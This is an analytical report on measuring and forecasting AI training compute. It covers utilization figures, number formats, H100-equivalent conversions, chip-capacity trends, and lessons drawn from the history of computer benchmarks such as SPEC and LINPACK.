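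The choice can reverse the apparent direction of a change. NVIDIA trained a model on 6,144 GB200s in a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, and switched to BF16 alone several times to look for errors. The chips performed about the same number of operations per second either way, but the reported MFU rose during the BF16 periods because the peak in the denominator was lower. The similar speeds also mean the shorter formats gave this run little or no speedup, despite their higher specified peaks.

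Even within one chip family, papers may use different BF16 peaks. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for each Blackwell chip. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 501-billion-parameter language model from Reflection AI, uses 2,250 trillion for a variant of the B300. Beam's reported MFU of 21 percent would be 19 percent with the higher peak.

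### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of hardware estimates because its developer published both the model's size and the chip time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining, plus 119,000 for adapting the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining by its chip time gives the average speed of each chip:

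3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) = 344 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is 35 percent of the BF16 peak of 989 trillion, or 17 percent of the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion.

Now suppose an outsider knew only the chip-hours. DeepSeek had announced that it trained in FP8, and 40 percent is a common guess for utilization, in the middle of Epoch AI's usual range. The estimate would be:

2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s × 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

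This is 2.3 times the true figure. The same guess with the BF16 peak gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, only 15 percent too high. The usual range of 30 to 50 percent comes largely from 16-bit training, so it works better with a 16-bit peak, even for a model trained mostly in 8 bits.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports an MFU above 35 percent, either 39 or 44 percent of the BF16 peak depending on how one counts attention. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary. The speed is 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip if one counts only the necessary half, and 432 trillion if one counts them all. The difference of 47 trillion is half of the attention step, so excluding attention entirely would give 338 trillion. That is within 2 percent of the 344 trillion above, so the three percentages describe the same speed and differ only in which operations they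 count.

The reported hours may leave out some lost time. They equal exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens times 14.8 trillion tokens, which suggests DeepSeek calculated them from a steady speed rather than adding up actual use. DeepSeek also says the total excludes earlier research and test runs.

### Failures and restarts

Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. When a chip fails, the whole job usually stops, then restarts and repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. According to *TrainMover* (2024), a job on 1,024 chips runs for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, while Llama 3's job on 16,000 chips averaged 2.7 hours. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, but still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a higher figure from ByteDance, whose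 ByteRobust system kept 9,600 chips training 97 percent of the time for three months, despite more than 38,000 detected failures.

Beam's developers pretrained on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, but only 77 percent of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The job restarted 103 times. A typical restart took 9.7 minutes, and the chips then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of their normal speed. The rest of the lost time includes 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. After the team fixed several problems, the productive share rose to 92 percent for the last fifth of the training steps.

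The average speed per chip depends on which of these losses it includes:

| Beam pretraining | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Stated peak | 2,250 | 100% |
| Steady training | 473 | 21% |
| Including slow periods after restarts | 405 | 18% |
| Including interruptions and other use of the cluster | about 312 | about 14% |

The last figure equals the stated BF16 peak of a single A100, a chip released in 2020. An outsider who knew how many chips were used and for how many days, and who assumed 40 percent utilization, would estimate 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 14 percent utilization, the estimate would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

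MFU normally covers only the time when training is running. An estimate based on calendar time therefore also has to account for interruptions, while one based on productive chip-hours already excludes them.

### Utilization has fallen on newer chips

The table lists published values for large training runs. All refer to 16-bit peaks, but they don't all count attention in the same way.

| Year | Training run | Chips | MFU |
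|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Narayanan and colleagues, 1 trillion parameters | 3,072 A100 | about 39% |
| 2022 | PaLM, Google | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| 2022 | Korthikanti and colleagues, 530 billion | 2,240 A100 | 54% |
| 2023 | LLaMA, Meta, 65 billion | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
| 2024 | *MegaScale*, 175 billion | 12,288 A100 | 55% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion (37 active) | 2,048 H800 | 39% |
| 2025 | Average of 608 jobs at NVIDIA | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% |
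| 2026 | Beam, 501 billion (23 active) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

PaLM's value comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and LLaMA's from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*.

Utilization rose on the A100 as developers improved their software, but it has been lower on newer chips. Peak speed grew 7.2-fold from the A100 to Beam's GB300, while sustained speed grew only 2.7-fold, from 172 trillion FLOP/s in *MegaScale* to 473 trillion in Beam.

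Faster chips are only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are also mixture-of-experts models. Such models have to send each token to the chips that hold its experts, and they do less arithmetic for each parameter they store. Comparing the two with each other removes most of this difference. Excluding attention operations, DeepSeek's chips sustained 344 trillion FLOP/s and Beam's sustained 473 trillion, 38 percent more, while the BF16 peak more than doubled. But this compares only two runs, by different companies whose software may differ in quality.

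Published values are probably also higher than typical ones, since developers have more reason to report a good result. Pedersen and colleagues put the healthy range at 35 to 50 percent, but NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks. The nine largest jobs in their sample, each on 5,888 H100s, averaged less than 14 percent. An analyst who assumes 40 percent for an unknown run on recent chips is therefore more likely to overestimate its compute than underestimate it.

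Very long texts lower the reported figure further. In the stages after pretraining, Beam's MFU was 13.7 percent with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with texts of up to 512,000. Some of this drop occurs because the developers don't count the operations of the attention step, which are about 2 percent of the total in pretraining but a much larger share when texts are long.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

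Utilization is usually lower when a model generates text, because it produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the active parameters for each token. In BF16, a parameter takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 operations, so the chip performs one operation per byte it reads. An H100 that serves one user can reach at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of its peak. If it serves 100 users at once, it can use each parameter 100 times for every time it reads it, which raises the limit to 34 percent. Processing a user's prompt is more efficient, since the model can process all the prompt's tokens together.

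Reinforcement learning combines this kind of work with training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of generating answers a critical bottleneck. For Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating answers for each chip that trained on them. The company hasn't published an MFU for this stage.

The ratio of chips gives a rough estimate of the whole cluster's MFU. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. If Beam trained once on every token it generated, and the two groups of chips kept pace with each other, each generating chip performed a twelfth to a sixteenth as many operations per second as a training chip. The average over all chips would then be 21 to 27 percent of the training chips' MFU. Even if the training chips reached the 18 percent MFU of pretraining, the cluster would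 have run at 4 to 5 percent of its peak. The true figure was probably lower, because the training chips recomputed all their activations. Assuming the usual 30 to 50 percent for such a cluster would overstate its compute roughly tenfold.

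## Compute trend lines and the forecasts built on them

Forecasters of AI compute usually start from peak specifications, because developers rarely publish how fast their chips actually ran. They plot the peaks by year, fit a growth rate and extend it. The choice of number format can change that rate a great deal. From NVIDIA's A100 to its Rubin, peak speed grew 1.5-fold per year measured in a single format, and 2.2-fold per year if the format was allowed to change along the way.

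### Growth within one format

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database covers more than 180 AI chips and takes their speeds mainly from manufacturers' data sheets. It gives each number format its own column and lists the speeds of a chip's ordinary processing units separately from those of its matrix units, such as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. A trend fitted to one column should therefore be unaffected by format changes.

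Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) fitted a trend line to the FP32 speed of chips that researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. Speed doubled every 2.3 years, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 2.6. It grew at nearly the same rate in a much larger set of 1,948 general-purpose GPUs.

At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes almost eight years. Switching from FP32 on ordinary units to a 16-bit format on matrix units brought roughly the same improvement at once. Epoch AI cautioned that this estimate used little data, and its figures for the speedup vary. On average, chips ran 16-bit operations on matrix units about 8 times as fast as their own FP32 operations, and INT8 operations 13 times as fast. The H100 ran them 15 and 30 times as fast, respectively.

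Estimates of speed growth within one number format also vary with the chips and period covered. Epoch AI now estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36 percent per year, doubling every 2.3 years. When it introduced the database, it estimated growth of about 20 percent per year in raw speed, excluding gains from matrix units and shorter formats. Over five years, speed increases 2.5-fold at 20 percent annual growth and 4.7-fold at 36 percent.

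Entries within a column can also be inconsistent. Epoch AI's documentation reserves the plain FP16 column for ordinary units. For the H100, the published data list 130 trillion FLOP/s in that column and 990 trillion in the matrix-unit column. For the B200, a Blackwell chip, both columns list 2,200 trillion. From the H100 to the B200, the plain column therefore rises 17-fold, while the matrix column rises 2.2-fold. Some AMD chips also have identical entries in both columns. Epoch AI finds a similar trend in FP32, so the effect on the 36 percent figure may be small, but anyone fitting a trend to recent chips alone should check these entries first.

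### H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by the largest chip designers, uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit peak of the chip ÷ dense 8-bit peak of the H100

A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its peak 8-bit speed, in either FP8 or INT8, divided by the H100's dense 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. An A100 peaks at 624 trillion INT8 operations per second, so it counts as 0.32 H100e.

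Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) adds a rule that chips without 8-bit support are measured by their 16-bit speed. Presumably that speed is still divided by the H100's 8-bit peak, because such a chip would have to do 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed. A chip with 500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and no 8-bit format would then count as 0.25 H100e, although it has half the H100's BF16 speed.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models, and that major AI companies also train in them. It argues that the choice rarely matters, since peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. This holds for the A100, H100 and Blackwell, but not for every chip:

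| Chip | H100s by 16-bit speed | H100s by 8-bit speed (H100e) | NVFP4 speed ÷ H100's FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | – |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

The TPU v4's H100e value comes from Epoch AI's sales table, which converts 66,457 of these chips to 9,234 H100e. The chip is apparently no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so its H100e value is half as large when measured in 8-bit. Rubin's value is more than twice as large in 8-bit as in 16-bit, because NVIDIA raised its FP8 speed far more than its BF16 speed.

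The H100e also treats FP8 and INT8 as interchangeable. The same sales table counts Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has no FP8, as about 0.77 H100e. The newer Ascend 950 would count as only 0.51 based on its FP8 speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Replacing a 910C with a 950 would look like a loss of capacity, even for a developer who wanted to train in FP8, which only the 950 supports.

The H100e does not reflect gains in 4-bit speed. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra both count as 2.5 H100e, even though Blackwell Ultra is 50 percent faster in the 4-bit format NVFP4. Another Epoch AI series, which tracks performance per dollar, does include this gain. For that series, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak speed in each format by the format's number of bits and uses the highest result. By this measure, the GB300 version of Blackwell Ultra equals 3.8 H100s.

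That series shows performance per dollar growing by about 49 percent per year from 2023 to 2025. The GB300 offers 2.33 times as much as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the older GB200 offers 1.76 times as much. Counting only FP8 speed lowers the GB300's figure to 1.55, below the GB200's, because the GB300 costs more and is no faster in FP8. GB300s made up over half of the tracked spending in the last quarter of 2025, so counting them by FP8 speed would lower that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 18 percent.

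An H100e figure also leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold, measured with a new index that includes memory and communication.

### Growth of global capacity

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips' combined capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

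The capacity that designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI contrasts this with roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when H100 sales took off. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total stock had grown faster than the additions, at 3.3-fold per year since 2022. A stock that starts small can grow faster than the yearly additions for a while, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth approaches that rate. Extending the 3.3-fold rate therefore assumes that growth in additions will speed up again.

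None of these figures include Rubin, because NVIDIA had not recognized any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If NVIDIA sells as many Rubin chips as it sold Blackwell Ultra chips, the compute it adds will rise 3.5-fold in H100e but only 1.6-fold in 16-bit speed. This 2.2-fold difference equals about ten months of growth at the current rate. Readers of the H100e series in 2027 could mistake it for faster growth in chip production.

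### From the A100 to Rubin

NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026. The table compares their peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, under four conventions. The last column shows how much peak speed would grow over five more years at the same rate.

| Convention | A100 | Rubin | Growth | Growth per year | Five more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 312 | 4,000 | 13× | 1.5× | 8× |
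| 8-bit, dense (INT8, then FP8) | 624 | 17,500 | 28× | 1.7× | 16× |
| Fastest AI floating-point format, dense (BF16, then NVFP4) | 312 | 35,000 | 112× | 2.2× | 51× |
| A100's dense BF16 speed and Rubin's sparse NVFP4 speed | 312 | 50,000 | 160× | 2.3× | 69× |

Forecasts based on annual growth of 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold differ sixfold after five years. The last row also compares a dense speed for one chip with a sparse speed for the other. With sparse speeds for both chips, the growth is 80-fold, or 2.1-fold per year.

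The 112-fold growth depends on excluding integer formats. The A100 could perform 1,248 trillion INT4 operations per second, and Rubin's NVFP4 speed is only 28 times that, the same increase as for 8-bit operations. Excluding integer formats is reasonable for training, since INT4 was useful mainly for running models, but it exaggerates the growth in a forecast of how many users a chip can serve.

A developer who trains large models would see growth between the first and third rows. In the earlier example of a run with 84 percent of its operations in NVFP4 and 16 percent in BF16, Rubin's average peak is 15,625 trillion FLOP/s. If each operation in such a run is worth about 0.7 BF16 operations, near the middle of the estimated exchange rates, that peak is equivalent to about 10,900 trillion BF16 FLOP/s. This is 35 times the A100's speed, or growth of 1.8-fold per year.

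Using FP8 instead of NVFP4 in the same example gives almost the same useful speed. The average peak drops to about 11,400 trillion FLOP/s, but each operation counts as about 0.93 BF16 operations, so the useful speed is about 10,600 trillion. The conversion rates are rough, and the calculation ignores utilization, which has been lower on newer chips. Still, it suggests that doubling Rubin's peak speed by moving from FP8 to NVFP4 may add little to how much training the chip can do.

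### Which errors matter in a forecast

Suppose that every measured speed equals the true speed multiplied by an error factor. The measured growth between two years is then:

measured growth = true growth × (error factor in the last year ÷ error factor in the first year)

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. For example, using sparse peaks doubles the BF16 speeds of both the A100 and the H100, so speed grows 3.2-fold from one to the other whether the peaks are dense or sparse. Likewise, a forecaster who assumes 40 percent utilization when the true figure is always 30 percent still gets the right growth rate.

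A constant error does affect forecasts of when compute will reach a certain level:

error in years = log(error factor) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

Fast growth makes forecasts of dates fairly tolerant of constant errors in measured compute. A twofold error shifts the date by nine months if compute grows 2.5-fold per year, and by six months if it grows fourfold per year, a common estimate for the training compute of the largest models.

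An error that changes over time is more harmful than a constant one because it distorts the growth rate. If utilization halves over six years, peak speed grows 12 percent per year faster than sustained speed. If the decline continues at the same rate for another five years, a forecast of sustained speed based on peaks will be 1.8 times the true value, in addition to any error in its starting point.

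A change of format is a one-time step, but a fitted trend line spreads it over the whole period. If growth is calculated from the first and last points, a tenfold step multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.26 in a ten-year series and by 1.58 in a five-year series. A least-squares fit, the usual method, can exaggerate the step further. With evenly spaced data and a step in the middle of ten years, it multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.41. If true growth were 1.35-fold per year, a forecaster would see 1.9-fold growth and extend it into years without a step.

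NVIDIA's chips show how changes in what is measured can make such a forecast look accurate. The P100 of 2016 had an FP32 speed of about 11 trillion FLOP/s, and the A100 reached 312 trillion in BF16 four years later. Extending this growth of 2.3-fold per year for another six years gives about 47,000 trillion FLOP/s in 2026. Rubin's BF16 speed is less than a tenth of that. Its sparse NVFP4 speed, 50,000 trillion, is close to the forecast, but only because NVIDIA kept adding shorter formats and eventually counted skipped operations.

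New number formats can't keep adding this much to growth indefinitely. Between the A100 and Rubin, the change from BF16 to NVFP4 contributed a factor of 8.75 to the 112-fold growth in peak speed. If 16-bit speed kept growing 1.5-fold per year, sustaining 2.2-fold overall for another five years would require a further factor of about six from new formats. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then 1. If each halving doubled the speed, the gain would be fourfold, and getting all of it would require training models with 1-bit numbers. Designers could also devote more of the chip to 4-bit circuits, as NVIDIA did with Rubin, but the chip's area limits how much this can add.

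### Peaks run ahead of practice

A chip's fastest format affects training only once developers use it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) measured how long developers took to adopt FP16 and BF16. The study started with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A program searched their technical reports and published code for terms such as "fp16", and a language model used the surrounding text to determine the training format for 272 of them.

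FP16 and BF16 each gained some adopters within two years, reached about half of new models around the third year and became the default within five. Epoch AI concluded that if FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard by around 2028, six years after the H100 introduced FP8 Tensor Cores. It suggested that 4-bit training might come later, but considered its stability an open problem.

The classifications seem reliable. Epoch AI found 8 errors when it checked them against 194 hand-labeled entries. A larger set of 570 models, not all of them notable, showed very similar trends. The forecast for FP8 is less certain because it rests on only two earlier transitions, both to 16-bit formats. Hardware, software and training recipes may not mature at the same speed for 8-bit or 4-bit formats as they did for 16-bit ones.

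The missing models may also differ from the 272. Developers of recent leading models often publish few technical details, and the study found that early adopters tend to be among the models trained with the most compute. The largest companies may therefore have switched to FP8 well before 2028. NVIDIA has since shown with its Nemotron 3 models that large-scale training in NVFP4 can work, but because it sells 4-bit hardware, its own use of the format is weak evidence of how quickly others will adopt it.

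For a forecast, how long developers take to adopt a new number format matters less than whether that delay changes. If they always adopt a format four years after it appears, the speed they use grows at the same long-run rate as peak speed, but four years behind. If 4-bit formats take longer to adopt than 16-bit formats did, the gap widens and a forecast based on peak speed becomes too high.

### Forecasting the largest supercomputers

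*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) calculates two series from the dense peak speeds in a dataset of about 500 systems. One uses each system's 16-bit speed. The other, called "Max OP/s", uses its highest speed in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format.

The team based its forecast on the 16-bit series for two reasons. The maximum would make systems from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice, since few developers trained in 8 bits then. Extending the maximum would also mean predicting that developers will keep moving to shorter formats, which the team did not want to do. The team acknowledged that the 16-bit series leaves out real gains from lower precision.

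Up to early 2025, the two series mostly agreed. They are likely to diverge as Rubin systems come online, because Rubin gains much more speed from 8-bit formats than the A100 and H100 do.

The 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold per year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold per year. Pilz and colleagues extended these rates from xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, and forecast that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

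This implies 10,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Rubin already exceeds that in FP8, at 17,500 trillion, but reaches only 4,000 trillion in BF16. Someone who checks the forecast against announced FP8 or NVFP4 speeds could therefore conclude years too early that it has come true.

Number format is only one of several choices that affect such trends. In a newer series from Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center, measured in H100e, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. Rubin can't be the reason for the faster growth, because it had barely begun to ship. Epoch's series covers a shorter period and includes only record holders, while Pilz and colleagues fitted their trend to all systems that ranked among the top ten when they started operating.

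### The AI Futures Project's forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It models the production of AI chips from bottlenecks in the supply chain and expresses the result in H100-equivalents, which the summary defines as AI-relevant compute whose "processing performance" is converted into units of the H100. Dean considers this measure most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for running models.

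That definition does not name a number format. The omission made little difference for the chips on sale in April 2025, but it matters for the later years of the scenario. Ten million Rubin chips would count as 40 million H100e by BF16 speed, 88 million by FP8 speed, and 177 million if their NVFP4 speed were compared with the H100's FP8 speed. To judge the forecast's accuracy, one would have to convert Rubin chips the way the forecast converted future chips. Otherwise, Epoch AI's 8-bit figures could make a forecast based on 16-bit speeds look too low, even if it correctly predicted the number and design of the chips.

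### The US advantage over China

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the US think tank Institute for Progress, estimated how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. Without US chip exports to China or smuggling, it estimated that the United States would gain between 21 times as much as China, if companies used FP8, and 49 times as much, if they used 4-bit formats wherever their chips supported them.

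Both figures assume the same number of chips. The Institute for Progress measured compute in units of the B300's FP8 speed. The B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, is three times as fast in FP4. The calculation treats 63 percent of US production, made up of NVIDIA chips, as able to use this speed. It adds 7 percent for Google's TPUs, whose INT4 operations are useful only for running models. If 4-bit operations double the speed of those TPUs, US compute grows by a factor of:

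0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.33

Multiplying 21 by 2.33 gives 49. China's total stays the same because the Institute for Progress assumed that Huawei's chips cannot perform 4-bit calculations.

An earlier report by the institute gave a ratio of 31 using bit weighting, under which the B300 gains a factor of only 1.5 from FP4.

The figure of 49 is probably too high, even for companies that adopt 4-bit formats. A training run that keeps 16 percent of its operations in BF16 would speed up only 1.9-fold on a B300 when the rest moves from FP8 to NVFP4. Using a speedup of 1.9 instead of 3 for the NVIDIA chips lowers the ratio to about 35. Huawei's Ascend 950, planned for 2026, supports MXFP4 at twice its FP8 speed. If China produced only chips like this, 4-bit formats would double its total, and the ratio would fall from 49 to about 25. The Institute for Progress expected only partial adoption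 of FP4 and a ratio within its range.

The report's argument about exports depends less on the format, because exports would remove most of the US advantage in either one. The report estimated that unrestricted sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China would shrink the advantage to between 1.3x and 4.0x in FP8, or between 2.1x and 6.7x with FP4, depending on Chinese demand.

These ratios cover one year's production under a strict export ban, not the two countries' existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

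## Lessons from earlier computer benchmarks

Long before AI, computer makers and their customers disagreed about what to count. They compared machines using benchmarks, which are standard tasks or programs that anyone can run and time. Several benchmarks became selling points, makers tuned their products to them, and the scores became a worse guide to how fast other programs would run. Benchmark maintainers responded with new rules and tests, often to address problems much like those that number formats and sparsity now cause.

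### MIPS

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer makers advertised speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. But some instructions do more work than others. DEC's VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, could add two numbers in memory with one instruction. The simpler processors of the 1980s needed four: two to load the numbers, one to add them and one to store the result. A simple processor at 4 MIPS therefore did these additions no faster than a VAX at 1 MIPS.

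A slower machine could even have a higher MIPS (million instructions per second) rating. Suppose a program consists of one million floating-point multiplications. Machine A has a floating-point circuit and needs one instruction per multiplication. It finishes in one second, so its rating is 1 MIPS. Machine B has no such circuit, so its software builds each multiplication from 50 simple integer instructions. It executes 5 million instructions per second, five times A's rating, but takes ten seconds to finish the program.

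Makers took advantage of this by quoting the speed of their shortest instructions. Buyers responded by rating machines on running time. The VAX counted as 1 MIPS by convention, although it executed only about half a million of its own instructions per second. A machine that ran a program five times as fast was rated at 5 "VAX MIPS". The H100-equivalent also expresses capacity relative to a reference machine, but it compares specifications instead of running times. A VAX MIPS rating depended on which program the tester ran, so people turned to the question of which program to use.

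### Whetstone and Dhrystone

Harold Curnow and Brian Wichmann published the Whetstone benchmark in 1976 to represent the scientific programs of the time. It executes each kind of statement about as often as those programs did. Reinhold Weicker's Dhrystone (1984) imitates programs that mainly handle text and whole numbers, such as operating systems.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, could easily simplify the Whetstone and Dhrystone benchmarks because neither calculates anything useful. A good compiler leaves out unnecessary work, and Dhrystone never used some of its results, so compilers deleted the steps that produced them. One line of Whetstone takes the square root of an exponential. Since √(eˣ) equals e^(x/2), some compilers replaced the square root with a division by two, although this pattern hardly occurs in other programs.

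Dhrystone also spends much of its time copying and comparing short strings of fixed length, so a faster copying routine could raise the score a lot but speed up most real programs only a little. Both tests fit into a processor's small, fast cache, so slow main memory did not lower a machine's score.

In 1988 Weicker released a second version of Dhrystone that uses the results it computes. Its rules also require testers to compile the program in two separate parts, so that the compiler can't tell which steps are unnecessary. These changes prevented most of the deletions but did nothing about string copying or the cache. Makers of small processors still quote "Dhrystone MIPS", the number of passes per second divided by 1,757, which was the VAX's score.

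### SPEC

A group of computer makers founded SPEC, the System Performance Evaluation Cooperative, in 1988 to replace small benchmark programs with larger ones. Its first suite, released in 1989, contained ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, SPEC divided the running time on a VAX computer by the running time on the tested machine, then averaged the ten ratios.

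The result of comparing two computers can depend on which programs are run and how the ratios of their times are averaged. Molero, Juiz and Rodeño (2004), in the Spanish textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos*, define the faster computer as the one that runs the programs in less time, but add that other programs can lead to a different conclusion. According to the book's preface, someone acting in bad faith can use comparison techniques to prove a hypothesis and its opposite. Suppose computer A runs one program in 1 second and another in 10, while computer B takes 10 seconds for the first and 1 for the second. Dividing B's times by A's gives 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times slower. Dividing A's times by B's gives the same average, so A looks about five times slower instead. SPEC avoided this problem by using the geometric mean,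 which for two ratios is the square root of their product. In this example it is 1 whichever computer is the reference.

SPEC combined its results with a geometric mean, but one weak test could still inflate the overall score. One of the ten programs, matrix300, multiplied matrices of 300 × 300 numbers and spent nearly all its time in a single line of code. Compiler writers found they could divide the matrices into blocks small enough for the cache and reuse each block many times before fetching the next. This made matrix300 several times faster, while most of the other programs gained nothing. A tenfold gain on one of ten programs multiplies the geometric mean by 10^(1/10), an increase of about 26 percent.

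The technique was legitimate, and today's software for AI chips uses it in every large matrix multiplication. But one loop had too much influence on a score that buyers took as a measure of general speed. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite, enlarged the set to 20 programs and gave separate scores for integer and floating-point work. It later introduced a "base" score, for which testers must compile all programs in a language with the same settings, and a "peak" score, which allows different settings for each program. SPEC has also replaced the whole suite several times.

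Manufacturers have continued to tune for individual benchmark programs. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as noncompliant because an Intel compiler contained an optimization that used advance knowledge of one program in the 2017 suite.

### LINPACK's fixed operation count

LINPACK, the best-known benchmark for supercomputers, began as an appendix to the manual for a library of linear algebra programs of the same name. In 1979 the library's developers listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 linear equations, to help users estimate how long their own problems would take, according to Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*. *The LINPACK Benchmark*, a history of the test, notes that they chose 100 equations because computers of the time had little memory.

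The standard solution method eliminates one unknown after another. To eliminate the first of n unknowns, the program subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each of the others, which takes about n² multiplications and n² subtractions. The next step works on a system with one equation and one unknown fewer. Adding up all the steps gives about 2/3 n³ operations. Calculating the unknowns from the simplified equations takes about 2n² more:

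operations = 2/3 n³ + 2n²

The LINPACK benchmark counts solving a system of 100 linear equations as about 687,000 operations, regardless of how many the computer actually performs. The reported speed is this count divided by the running time. Model FLOP utilization similarly counts only the operations a model requires.

When a benchmark credits a fixed number of operations, a solver cannot raise its score by doing extra work, but it can by using a method that needs fewer operations. Strassen's method multiplies two matrices, each divided into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. If a solver spent all its time on matrix multiplications and applied the method once to each, it would need at least 7/8 of the original time, so its credited speed could rise by up to 14 percent. A machine that normally ran at 90 percent of its peak could then score up to 103 percent.

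The TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993, restricts how machines may solve the equations in its benchmark. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the solver must use the standard elimination method in 64-bit arithmetic. The rules exclude Strassen's method, solving in lower precision and then refining the result, and software that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integers. Testers can choose the number of equations, because a modern machine would solve 100 equations far too quickly.

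China's LineShine, which leads the list, solved a system of 37,647,359 equations at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). The formula gives 3.56 × 10²² operations, so the run took about four and a half hours. The matrix alone filled 11 petabytes of memory. In *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) use a slightly more exact count, with 3/2 n² instead of 2n² as the second term, but for LineShine the difference is one part in 50 million.

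### How accurate the answer has to be

After the run, the benchmark program, called High Performance Linpack (HPL), puts the solution x back into the equations Ax = b and measures how far the two sides differ. The result is valid only if:

‖Ax − b‖ ÷ ((‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n × ε) < 16

The double bars stand for the magnitude of a matrix or a list of numbers, and ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The formula divides by n because larger systems accumulate more rounding error.

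This makes the check looser as n grows. The allowed relative error rises from 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ with 100 equations to 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ with LineShine's 37.6 million, which is about the error of rounding a single number to FP32. A solution calculated entirely in FP32 would accumulate many such errors and might still fail, but the check alone no longer rules out lower precision by a wide margin, so the rule about the method of solution also matters.

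### The TOP500 list

HPL's major advantage over a peak specification is that the machine has to exist and work. LineShine's measured speed is 80 percent of its theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is second at 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, followed by Frontier (1.353 × 10¹⁸), Aurora (1.012 × 10¹⁸) and Germany's JUPITER Booster (1.000 × 10¹⁸). LineShine entered the list in June 2026, and the top ten did not change in the November edition (TOP500, 2026).

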